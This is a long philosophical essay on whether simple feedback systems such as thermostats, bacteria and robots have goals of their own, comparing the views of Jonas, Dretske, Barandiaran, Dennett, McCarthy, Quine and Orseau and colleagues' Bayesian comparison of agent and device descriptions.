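In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the cybernetic view confuses carrying out a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo's sensor and rudder let it carry out, without further help, the purpose of the navy that fires it, but this doesn't make the purpose its own. An animal also has senses and muscles, but according to Jonas it has needs as well, and without them it would have no reason to act on what it senses. An organism has to keep going to exist at all, so things can go well or badly for it. A feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, and nothing goes badly for a thermostat when a room gets cold.

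Jonas's distinction works best when a machine is carrying out somebody's purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon pursues victims whom nobody meant it to harm, so its pursuit carries out no one's purpose. Jonas would have to say that this behavior has no purpose, and that we call it pursuit only because it looks like pursuit. This position is consistent, though it may not be persuasive.

It is also unclear when something matters to a system. If mattering requires feelings, we do not know whether anything matters to a bacterium. If it requires only that the system would cease to exist without certain things, far more systems qualify, including flames and whirlpools, and we need a way to distinguish organisms from these.

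### Beliefs, desires and learning

In his 1950 rejoinder to Rosenblueth and Wiener, Taylor argues that behaviour is purposeful only if whatever is behaving desires some outcome and believes that the behaviour will help bring it about. His account does not mention life. The desire may be unfelt and the belief may be tacit. For example, someone whose chair collapses believed that it would hold, even if they never thought about it.

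This makes goals as definite as desires. The cat at the empty mousehole wants a mouse, so its goal is a mouse and not a bowl of cream. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* makes an argument about vending machines which suggests that, even if beliefs can be tacit, a thermostat does not tacitly believe that closing its contact will warm the room. If a vending machine wanted nickels, it would have some state in which it did whatever it "thought" would bring it one, and it has no such state. According to the essay, the case for thermostats is somewhat better, and we can learn something by treating one as if it had beliefs, but there is still something wrong with doing so. A person who wants a warm room and finds the heater broken may light a fire or shut a window, whereas the thermostat closes its contact whether or not the wire behind it is still connected to anything.

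Fred Dretske's *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999) concerns the part thought has to play in purposeful behaviour. Dretske held that what a system's states mean has to explain its behaviour, not merely accompany it. In a thermostat, the curvature of a metal strip indicates the temperature and switches the heater. But the heater comes on because the strip is straight, and it would come on just the same if somebody had straightened the strip with pliers. The fact that curvature indicates temperature explains why an engineer wired the strip to the heater, but not why the thermostat turns the heater on.

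Dretske thought that natural selection does for plants what an engineer does for an artifact. In one of his examples, the scarlet gilia changes the colour of its flowers from red to white in midsummer, when the hummingbirds that prefer red leave and the hawkmoths that prefer white remain. Some internal state of the plant tracks the season and causes the change. The fact that this state indicates the season explains why plants with such a mechanism left more offspring, but it doesn't guide the individual plant.

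Learning is different because it happens within one animal's life. Suppose a bird eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids such butterflies. Some state of its brain registers orange and black wings, and that state now makes the bird hold back because of what it registers. The state's meaning has changed the connections in the same animal whose behaviour we want to explain.

By this standard, a bacterium that doesn't learn is no more an agent than a thermostat, and neither is a spider spinning its first web. But a machine might meet the standard, such as a controller that begins with random connections between several sensors and switches and keeps those that bring it some reward. Learning doesn't make the goal completely definite either. The bird will also avoid a harmless butterfly with similar wings, and it is as hard to say whether this is a mistake as it was when the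 frog snapped at a pellet.

### Goals and benefits

Bedau argues that marbles and pendulums lack goals because their steady states are good for nobody. To test this, Bedau imagines a marble in a bowl that serves as a creature's organ of balance, or that somebody uses to check whether a surface is stable. The marble moves exactly as it did before it had a use, but it now has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. Complexity without benefit is not enough for a goal. For example, a solar system with many moons and rings may contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

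Bedau holds that something is good for a thing only if it serves that thing's own interests, which do not depend on how anyone else values the thing. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant has no attitude to water. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a supply of water to continue, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off.

This only partly rules out thermostats having goals. Bedau counts a steam engine with a governor as goal-directed because the regulation benefits the people who use the engine, and a thermostat in an occupied house qualifies for the same reason. But the benefit is to the occupants, so the goal is not the thermostat's own. Whether there is a goal also seems to depend on whether anyone is there to benefit. If mice nest in the shed with the accidental thermostat, and the warmth helps their young survive the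 winter, the mice benefit. It would be odd if the device acquired a goal when they moved in and lost it when they left. Bedau presents benefit as at least part of what equilibrium systems lack, so the account could include a further condition that excludes the case of the mice.

Some philosophers explain what is good for a thing by its natural purpose, so explaining purposes by what is good may be circular. Bedau replies that there are other theories of value, and that two notions can be informative even if they depend on each other. The reply seems fair, but we still need to know why plants, unlike whirlpools, have interests.

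### Norms from self-maintenance

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) try to trace a system's norms to how it keeps itself in existence. For simple cases, they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably to mean a condition that a process must achieve. They begin with the three requirements behind Abel and colleagues' definition of an agent: a boundary, activity and norms. Each must come from the system itself.

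The first requirement addresses the problem of drawing boundaries. An observer can count the desk, the lamp and the pen as one system, but only because the observer finds it useful. If every system's identity depended on an observer, the observer's own identity would depend on another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some systems must mark off their own boundaries. A living cell does so by producing the membrane that encloses it.

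The second requirement, which they call interactional asymmetry, is harder to pin down. Supplying the energy isn't necessary, because a gliding bird acts while the wind carries it. Statistical measures of influence do not help much either, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in nearly the same way. What distinguishes the diver is the jump, which changed the conditions under which body and surroundings affected each other. In slightly simplified notation, with *S* for the state of the system, *E* for that of its environment and *Q* for the conditions on their interaction, they write:

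*dS*/*dt* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

*dE*/*dt* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is among the conditions *Q*

The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third holds only for certain periods and represents the system changing one of the conditions.

A thermostat can fit these equations if *S* is the curvature of its strip, *E* is the temperature of the room, and *p* is whether the heater is on. When the curvature crosses a threshold, *p* changes, and a room that was cooling begins to warm. But we could also treat the heater as one more variable in the first two equations, and the asymmetry would disappear. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that this is often the modeller's choice, which supports Abel and colleagues' argument that the conditions for agency hold only relative to a frame of reference.

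The third requirement matters most for thermostats. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person who has them, but they are not actions because they do not follow any norm of that person's. Conversely, when a mother cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies a norm of the kitten's by keeping its temperature within the limits it needs to survive, but the mother is the one acting. Similarly, when a thermostat heats the room where a kitten is sleeping, the warmth satisfies the kitten's norm, but it remains to be shown that it satisfies any norm of the thermostat's.

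Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a kind of organisation that would meet all three requirements. Put a little more simply than in their definition, a system is an agent in a particular interaction with its environment if and only if:

1. it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others and makes at least one other possible, so that any of them would tend to run down if isolated;
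2. it depends on certain conditions, which in turn depend on the environment; and
3. it changes the constraints on the interaction in ways that help to maintain some of the processes that make it up.

Norms come from the first two parts. The processes run down unless they support one another, so the network lasts only while each process works within certain limits and the environment supplies certain things. Some changes therefore threaten the system and others help it, whatever anyone thinks of them. The third part requires the system to do something about those changes. Barandiaran and colleagues quote a later essay in which Jonas writes that, for a living thing, "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". According to Barandiaran (2025), *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, in such systems goals replace equilibria, norms replace laws and actions replace events.

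This argument may assume a norm rather than derive one. The whirlpool will stop without a supply of water, but it doesn't follow that it ought to continue, or that stopping would be a failure. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that the whirlpool fails the third part of the definition because it does nothing to secure its water. That excludes the whirlpool, but doesn't fully explain why doing something to continue makes continuing a success. A sceptic could accept the whole description of how a cell keeps itself going and still regard "success" as a label we apply to it.

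### A thermostat and a bacterium

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, the long filaments on its surface. When they turn one way, the cell swims fairly straight. When some of them turn the other way, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. The cell compares the current concentration of certain chemicals with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration of a sugar is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs towards the source last longer than its runs away from it, and it drifts towards the source.

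In outline, the bacterium is much like a thermostat. Both have a sensor, a two-position switch and a very short memory, and neither has a map of its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium encounters only a series of changing intensities, and that the spatial gradient, obvious to us, is irrelevant from its point of view.

The bacterium then takes in the sugar and uses it to repair its membrane and build new flagella and receptors, which it uses to find more sugar. If it goes without food for long enough, it falls apart. The heat from the thermostat's heater, by contrast, does not maintain the strip, and a strip left in a drawer for ten years will still bend when it gets warm. The thermostat therefore fails the first part of the definition, since the strip, contact and heater work together but none of them keeps the others in existence. The bacterium meets all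 three parts, and Barandiaran and colleagues count it as an agent.

But the bacterium may be more like the thermostat than this suggests. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. The receptors control the steering whether or not the cell benefits. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They hold that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's present state, acts on the agent as an external constraint. By that standard, the steering of Adler's mutants is something like a thermostat inside a cell. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify reflexes and other mechanisms that work independently of the rest of the organism but still help it, and a good part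 of bacterial behaviour may belong in that group.

### Goals as constraints on behaviour

Barandiaran and Rama extend the account to animals that have nervous systems and habits. Some theorists identify a goal with an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. Barandiaran and Rama object that whatever state a system ended up in would then be its goal, so the system could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Goals also disappear once an agent has reached them, but an attractor remains after the system has settled there, as when a marble comes to rest.

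They propose that a goal is a second-order constraint, which governs how an animal combines its skills and habits. They compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet. The slopes guide the ball, but its weight also changes the slopes, and when it reaches the bottom of a hollow the whole surface takes on a new shape. They add that the agent is the organisation that shapes the sheet, not the ball.

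Behaviour is directed at a goal in this sense only if the goal shapes it from start to finish. If someone happens to find a banknote while walking, getting the banknote was not the goal of the walk, but it is the goal of bending down to pick it up. During the action, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. Success must lead to something else that the agent has reason to do. Failure must also affect what the agent does next, for example by leading it to adjust and try again, use a different method, or give up and turn to another goal.

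A thermostat compensates for disturbances very well, but it cannot change its approach when compensation fails. In a cold spell too severe for its heater, it keeps heating just as it would at the start of any cold morning, because it has no other method or goal to turn to. Barandiaran and Rama regard repetition regardless of the result as a sign that behaviour is not goal-directed. They would call an artefact goal-directed in a looser sense, towards an end that its designer or user assigned, but not purposeful.

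This standard is demanding, and a bacterium may not meet it either. A bacterium that finds no sugar keeps swimming and tumbling. On the 2009 account, it has norms because it has to keep itself alive, but the later requirements seem to demand a wider range of behavior than most bacteria have.

### A robot that shoots at blue

The view that simple machines have no goals need not rest on a theory of life. In the essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires at any part of the image that is blue enough. Observers would say that it is trying to rid the world of blue objects. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of something blue. The robot shoots at the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. If it wanted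 less blue, it should have shot the projector. Alexander concludes that the robot is executing a program, not minimising anything, and that the goal is the observers' interpretation.

Adding intelligence would not help by itself. Alexander imagines giving the robot a separate module that is as intelligent as a person but has no control over the laser. Even if the module understood holograms perfectly, the robot would still shoot at them.

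The hologram plays the same role for the robot as the candle does for the thermostat, but the thermostat is a harder case for Alexander's argument because it gets feedback from its results. The robot fires and moves on without checking whether the blue has gone. A control theorist can agree that the robot doesn't minimise blue in the world and still hold that the thermostat controls the temperature of its strip.

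Alexander's argument may also prove too much. We can explain everything a bacterium does by its chemistry, and perhaps everything a person does by the activity of neurons, without mentioning goals. If such a complete explanation shows that the thermostat has no goal, it shows the same for us. Avoiding this conclusion requires a reason to think that some mechanisms amount to having a goal and others do not, which brings back the questions about needs, beliefs and learning.

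### Whether the bacterium has one goal

If self-maintenance gives a bacterium goals of its own, its goal might be to survive, to reach sugar, or to keep the signal from its receptors rising. These possibilities differ in the same way as the thermostat's candidate goals of a comfortable household, a warm room and a warm strip.

Some evidence favours the view that bacteria aim at survival rather than sugar. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, describe how bacteria that normally swim towards sugars and amino acids turn away when the concentration is high enough to harm them, for example by upsetting their water balance. A bacterium whose goal was as much sugar as possible would keep going. But the cell must detect the danger somehow, so one can always suggest that its goal is some combined signal from all its sensors. It would then succeed whenever the signal was right, even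 if the signal came from a chemical it could not digest and it was starving.

The self-maintenance account gives a reason to reject this suggestion. Swimming towards useless chemicals doesn't help to keep the cell in existence, so it is a failure by the cell's own norms. The account has this advantage over the control-theoretic view without appealing to the history of selection. It is less helpful when the benefit is indirect. Horibe and Suzuki report that *E. coli* responds to rising temperature by switching off genes for using oxygen, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a shortage of oxygen. When the connection is reversed, populations of bacteria can evolve to weaken the response. This is good evidence that the response concerns oxygen more than warmth, but it is about many generations, and the norms were supposed to lie in the present organisation of one cell.

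Barandiaran and Rama would probably deny that the candidate goals are rivals. On their account, goals are nested, each a means to a more general one, up to the maintenance of the whole organisation. An animal may be moving its arm, reaching for food and keeping itself alive all at once. If one means fails, it tries another, which shows which goal it was pursuing. This is a sensible answer, and it gives the series of goals a natural end. In a thermostat, however, the contact closes so that the heater runs, so that the room warms, so that the tenant is comfortable, so that the landlord keeps the tenant, and nothing in the device determines where the series ends.

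But nested goals can be as uncertain as any others. Barandiaran and Rama discuss an experiment in which an adult hides a toy several times in place A, where an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant often searches at A again. Barandiaran and Rama take the infant's goal to be the toy, so that searching at A is a mistake, and they attribute the mistake to a conflict between a habit of reaching towards A and a fresh memory of B. Infants who fail to find the toy tend to look at the adults more, as if something unexpected had happened, which supports this interpretation. Yet Barandiaran and Rama allow that pleasing the adult may be one of the infant's goals, and they describe a habit as having the goal of repeating itself, which the infant achieves by searching at A.

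It is also not obvious that survival is the most general goal. A salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, and a bacterium divides into two cells and arguably stops being the same individual. Self-maintenance explains these goals only if we decide that what maintains itself is not the single organism. Barandiaran and colleagues allow several self-maintaining organisations to overlap, including networks of habits. A smoker's habit may then set one norm and the smoker's lungs another, so an action may succeed by one norm and fail by the other.

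### A thermostat that looks after itself

Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency in conditions that call for regulation, but not necessary. A machine could therefore be an agent, so we can ask how much we would have to add to a thermostat to make it one.

Suppose first that the thermostat runs on a battery, which it recharges from the heat of the stove it controls. It now depends on its own activity to keep working. But if the battery runs down, the thermostat stops, and someone can restart it next winter. Its parts stay intact, so on Jonas's account it still has nothing to lose.

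Now suppose the contacts corrode within days unless the device replaces them, the machinery for making contacts needs power, and the battery freezes and cracks if the shed gets too cold. Each process depends on others, and heating the shed helps keep them all going. This device meets the definition, or comes very close, so a defender of the view should accept that it has goals of its own. This may seem strange, but it is hard to see a principled objection once we no longer require that something be alive to have goals. Taylor and Dretske would still object, because the device has no beliefs and doesn't learn.

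A self-maintaining thermostat's own goal might differ from the one on its dial. If its battery is safe at any temperature above 5 °C and somebody has set the dial to 20, the device's own norms require only that the shed stay above 5. The extra fifteen degrees serve whoever set the dial, and may harm the device if they use up its fuel. On this view, making a thermostat self-maintaining gives it a new goal rather than making the assigned goal its own. The new goal is rather vague, since every temperature from 5 °C up to whatever would damage the device is equally acceptable.

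### Whether the view explains the indeterminacy

According to this view, a thermostat's goals are indeterminate because they come from people who want different things from it. Horibe and Suzuki similarly distinguish a system's own dynamics from the model an observer uses to describe it as if it had aims. They also hold that people set the objectives of artificial systems from outside. This explains why different people attribute different aims to the same system.

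A control theorist will reply that the thermostat regulates the same thing whatever the landlord and tenant want, namely the temperature of its bimetallic strip, or perhaps the strip's curvature. Someone who ties goals to self-maintenance can accept this and still deny that the regulated value is a goal, because nothing is at stake for the thermostat. The two sides then agree about everything the device does and disagree about what the word "goal" requires. If a goal requires something at stake, the thermostat has none, and this conclusion does not depend on there being many candidate descriptions.

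Having something at stake also doesn't make a goal definite. A bacterium can die, but we can still argue about whether its goal is survival or sugar. A thermostat's goal comes from its designer, and it can even be more exact than the bacterium's if the designer wrote it down.

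## The view that goals belong to the best interpretation of a system

Daniel Dennett thought that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour gives it, whether or not it is alive, can learn or has anything at stake. He denied that there is an extra ingredient, of the kind some philosophers look for, that turns apparent goals into real ones. On this view, a thermostat can have a goal in a modest way. But if two interpretations predict its behaviour equally well, there may be nothing else that makes one of them correct.

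### Three ways of predicting a thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the system is made of, for instance to calculate how far a thermostat's strip bends at 18 °C. In the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the system will behave as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when the clock cannot work as designed, for example when it is full of liquid helium.

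In the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would further its desires if its beliefs were true. For example, we might say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 °C and believes that it is at 18, and so predict that it will turn on the heater. We normally assume that a system has true beliefs about anything relevant to its desires that its senses have been able to detect. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

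Dennett had introduced the idea ten years earlier in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He claims that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable in this way. The strategy works very well on people, fairly well on other mammals, and a little on lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning "wants" to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

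Interpretation may seem to give every object a goal. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He replies that this interpretation gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. That is a good answer to the worry that every object has some goal, but it also seems to count against the thermostat. An engineer who knows the temperature at which the contact closes gains no predictive power by adding that the thermostat wants a warm room. Dennett admits that for a simple thermostat the intentional stance is a crutch, which engineers can do without. He still counts the thermostat as an intentional system, though about the poorest one that could still be of interest.

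### Three beliefs and one goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, worked out which beliefs a thermostat might have. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it.

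McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. It also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

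McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and says he included the example partly as a provocation. His reasons for ascribing beliefs and goals apply better to complicated machines. Someone with the complete listing of a computer program may still be unable to observe its current state, and a simulation of it might run a billion times too slowly. Describing the program by its beliefs and goals may also be closer to what the programmer had in mind, which makes faults easier to find. The benefit is smaller for thermostats, but the same three beliefs and one goal fit every model, even though different models measure the temperature by different mechanisms.

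The upstairs rooms of McCarthy's house once became too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had kept the controls from shutting off the hot water. Thinking about beliefs gave McCarthy a list of possible faults without requiring him to know how each device worked inside. Likewise, he would say that a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after its wires to the furnace have been cut, because this helps us see what needs fixing.

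McCarthy also considers giving the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and finds it unclear which version is better. The difference resembles the one between aiming at a band and aiming at exactly 20 °C. No experiment on the device can distinguish those two goals, but assuming that it is rational gives us some reason to choose one. Our thermostat keeps heating until the room reaches 20.5 °C. If it wanted exactly 20 °C and knew that the room was at 20.3 °C, it should already have switched the heater off. To maintain that it wants exactly 20 °C, we would have to add that it cannot tell 20.3 from 20, or that it is trying to reduce wear on its contact. If it wants only to stay within the band, we need no such additions. McCarthy prefers ascriptions that explain the same behaviour with fewer beliefs, so his criteria seem to favour the band.

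They do not settle whether the goal concerns the room or the strip. A thermostat beside a candle can be interpreted as wanting a warm room and falsely believing that it has one, or as wanting a warm strip and correctly believing that it has one. Both interpretations predict that the heater will stay off. Dennett's preference for true beliefs supports the strip interpretation, but his instruction to consider the system's purpose supports the room interpretation, as does McCarthy's interest in repairs.

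McCarthy suggests that when several ascriptions of beliefs to a system are reasonably good, the system has only the beliefs that appear in all of them. If we apply the same rule to goals, the thermostat has neither the goal of a warm room nor the goal of a warm strip, because each is missing from at least one good interpretation. Yet every good interpretation includes some goal. So it could be true that the thermostat has a goal, even though we can't truly say of any particular goal that the thermostat has it. This is odd, but philosophers who study vague words have accepted similar results.

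McCarthy expected that two radically different ascriptions would rarely fit a system of practical interest equally well. He compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram. People never prove that their solution is the only one, but they almost never find a second unless the message is very short. If a cipher replaces each letter with another, three letters could stand for "cat", "dog" or "sun", but a full page will hardly ever make sense in two ways. A thermostat's behaviour is more like the three letters, so very different ascriptions may fit it equally well.

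### Adding senses and actions

Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, then removes most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Considered apart from its connections, then, it believes only that some *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and that if it wants *A* to be more *F* it should do *K*. The mechanism alone doesn't determine whether *F* means "warm", "full" or "fast".

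Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it a kind of eye to see people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold the room is. He teaches it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He lets it choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives the machine's internal states more connections to the world and to one another, which makes it harder to find anything else it could be regulating. The original switch would work just as well in a water tank, but a machine that watches for shivering people and orders fuel would be useless there. Dennett thinks one interpretation is eventually "practically (but never in principle)" forced on us.

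The same holds for people, according to Dennett. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. Someone suddenly moved to this Twin Earth would notice no difference, so even a person's internal organisation does not completely fix what their thoughts are about. But a person would fail to notice the move only if the new planet were a near-perfect copy of Earth, whereas a thermostat would work the same way if it were suitably connected to a water tank. Dennett concludes that people and thermostats differ only in degree, though very greatly, and that there is no exact point at which a machine begins to represent the world.

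Dennett says a thermostat's belief is about the boiler it is fastened to. In practice, this settles whether the thermostat's goal concerns a room or a tank of water, but not the choices that have troubled the other theories. The strip, the air in the room and the comfort of the occupants all lie along the same causal chain, and the thermostat is connected to all of them, so the connection doesn't determine which one the goal is about.

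More senses and actions do help with some of those choices. If a candle warms the sensor of a thermostat with an eye, the machine may see people shivering and turn up the heat anyway. That makes sense if it wants the people to be warm, but not if it wants a warm strip. Behaviour could even show whether the machine aims at exactly 20 °C or at the band. Suppose it can order its own spare parts, and a finer switch would hold the room between 19.9 and 20.1 °C. If it pays extra for the finer switch, we have a reason to say it aims at exactly 20. An ordinary thermostat can't reveal such a preference, so we have no reason to think it has one.

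However, each added ability also makes new interpretations possible. The goal of a machine that watches for shivering might be to keep people warm, or it might be to detect no shivering, which would also be achieved if everyone left. Dretske's magnetic bacteria raised the same difficulty. Dennett's argument is convincing about the original interpretations, because each new ability gives them another way to fail, but it is less clear that the total number of interpretations falls.

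Dennett does not think there is always a single best interpretation, even of a person. When somebody holds contradictory beliefs or deceives themselves, applying the intentional stance yields no clear answer, and on Dennett's view there is then no fact about exactly what the person believes. Two rival interpretations may be about equally good and better than any others, and this tie is itself an objective fact about the person.

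Language can make desires seem more exact than they were. In one of Dennett's examples, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The customer had no particular number in mind, but someone who answers "forty" may then want exactly forty because they said so. Like the customer before the question, a thermostat has no goal as precise as exactly 20 °C, and it cannot acquire one by answering.

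### Quine's translators

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a more general reason to doubt that there is a single correct interpretation of a person. In his example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. To decide between these, the linguist might point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai. But the word the linguist takes to mean "same" might mean "belonging to the same animal as". Quine held that enough adjustments of this kind can make either translation fit everything the speakers say and do.

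On Quine's thesis, several equally legitimate systems of translation may turn the same foreign sentence into English sentences that differ in truth value. Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, points out that this is awkward for our ordinary notion of belief. If we learn what people believe from the sentences they sincerely accept, the beliefs we ascribe to them will depend on which system we use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* concludes that there can never be a uniquely correct way of determining what someone means and believes.

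If Quine was right, people, like thermostats, have more than one perfectly good interpretation, and differ from thermostats only in how many interpretations they rule out. But many philosophers think he was wrong, or that the indeterminacy matters little. *Determinacy of Translation* maintains that there is a fact about what people mean and that we can generally tell what it is. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree and suggests that the degree is probably not very high.

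The link between Quine's thesis and Dennett's may also be weaker than it looks. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) agrees with Dennett that if no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, there is no fact about which it believes. But he rejects Quine's thesis, and sees no conflict in doing so. According to Bennett, sentences, unlike thoughts, have parts with meanings of their own. The word "rabbit" appears in thousands of sentences, and we can test our translation of it against each one, so words may have definite meanings even where thoughts are indefinite. A thermostat's "too cold" is a single state with no parts to test. This looks like a difference in kind between thermostats and creatures with a language, although Dennett could reply that it is one of degree, because a language only gives us a much longer cryptogram to solve.

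Most of the thermostat's candidate goals also differ from Quine's examples. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached rabbit parts, but a candle near the thermostat can warm its strip without warming the room. The thermostat would have no clear goal even if Quine were wrong about every human language.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation, though they left out the design stance. They compare two kinds of description of a system, given a record of its inputs and outputs. A "device" description gives a rule for getting from inputs to outputs. An "agent" description names something the system is trying to maximise and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for doing so.

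Let *x* be the inputs and *y* the outputs. *M*_d is the probability of *y* given *x* according to the device descriptions, averaged with a prior weight for each, and *M*_g is the corresponding average for the agent descriptions. If we start out with no preference between agents and devices, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

In the most general version, a device description ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight, and goals can be weighted in the same way. The thermostat is therefore a borderline case. If its rule and its goal take about as long to state and predict its behaviour equally well, the formula gives a probability of about one half. Orseau and colleagues contrast the thermostat with the network that chooses moves in the go program AlphaGo. The network can play well by reacting to each position without searching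 ahead, but its rule is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. A purely reactive system can therefore be a much better candidate for the intentional stance than a thermostat.

The thermostat was only an informal example. The experiments used a triangle that moved up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons, along paths that the experimenter chose. In the device descriptions, each move depended only on the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead. Four possible previous moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, and a fixed rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4^24 (about 280 trillion) possible rules. The agent descriptions had only four goals, one per balloon, and allowed for mistakes. Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that one kind of description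 gave to the path, so lower scores are better.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| A roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
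| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and the path made little sense as a set of reactions. For the random moves, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. This is weak evidence about the triangle, because the formula compares only agent and device descriptions and must favor one even when both are poor. Here, giving each move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either description.

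The path that changed direction shows most clearly how the classification depends on what the observer assumes about agents. Orseau and colleagues first assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout. On that assumption, the agent score was 92.14, worse than the device score, and the triangle looked like a device. When they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score for the same path fell to 30.30 and the triangle looked like an agent.

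The method can also estimate which goal an agent has, but only from a list that somebody has drawn up. Suppose we add the goal of reaching the square where the magenta balloon is. The balloons never move, so each path is as probable under this goal as under the goal of reaching the balloon. Observing the triangle for longer cannot change the relative probability of the two goals, which stays at the ratio of their prior weights. Evidence can remove the prior's influence only between descriptions that make different predictions, so Orseau and colleagues' expectation that this influence will vanish quickly does not hold here. When the predictions are the same, the choice depends on which description is shorter, and that can vary with the language we write them in. A later paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), reports a proof that every system has at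 least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett by imagining Martians who understand us as well as clever engineers understand thermostats. They can predict everything we do from the motions of particles, so they don't need to attribute beliefs and desires to us. If having a goal just means being usefully interpreted as having one, we seem to have goals relative to ourselves but not relative to the Martians.

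Some people accept that agency depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's knowledge and biases. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, holds that no observer-independent fact makes a system an agent, and that a system stops looking like an agent when we understand its mechanics perfectly.

Dennett resists the conclusion, arguing that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance but not how well it would work. A Martian who predicts the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares misses a real pattern if it does not see that countless other movements would have affected the market in the same way. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. A woman says on the telephone that somebody is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for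 a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, so the human's success would look like magic to it.

The reply is much stronger for people than for thermostats. An engineer who knows the temperatures at which a thermostat's contact opens and closes has missed very little, perhaps only that devices built quite differently do the same job.

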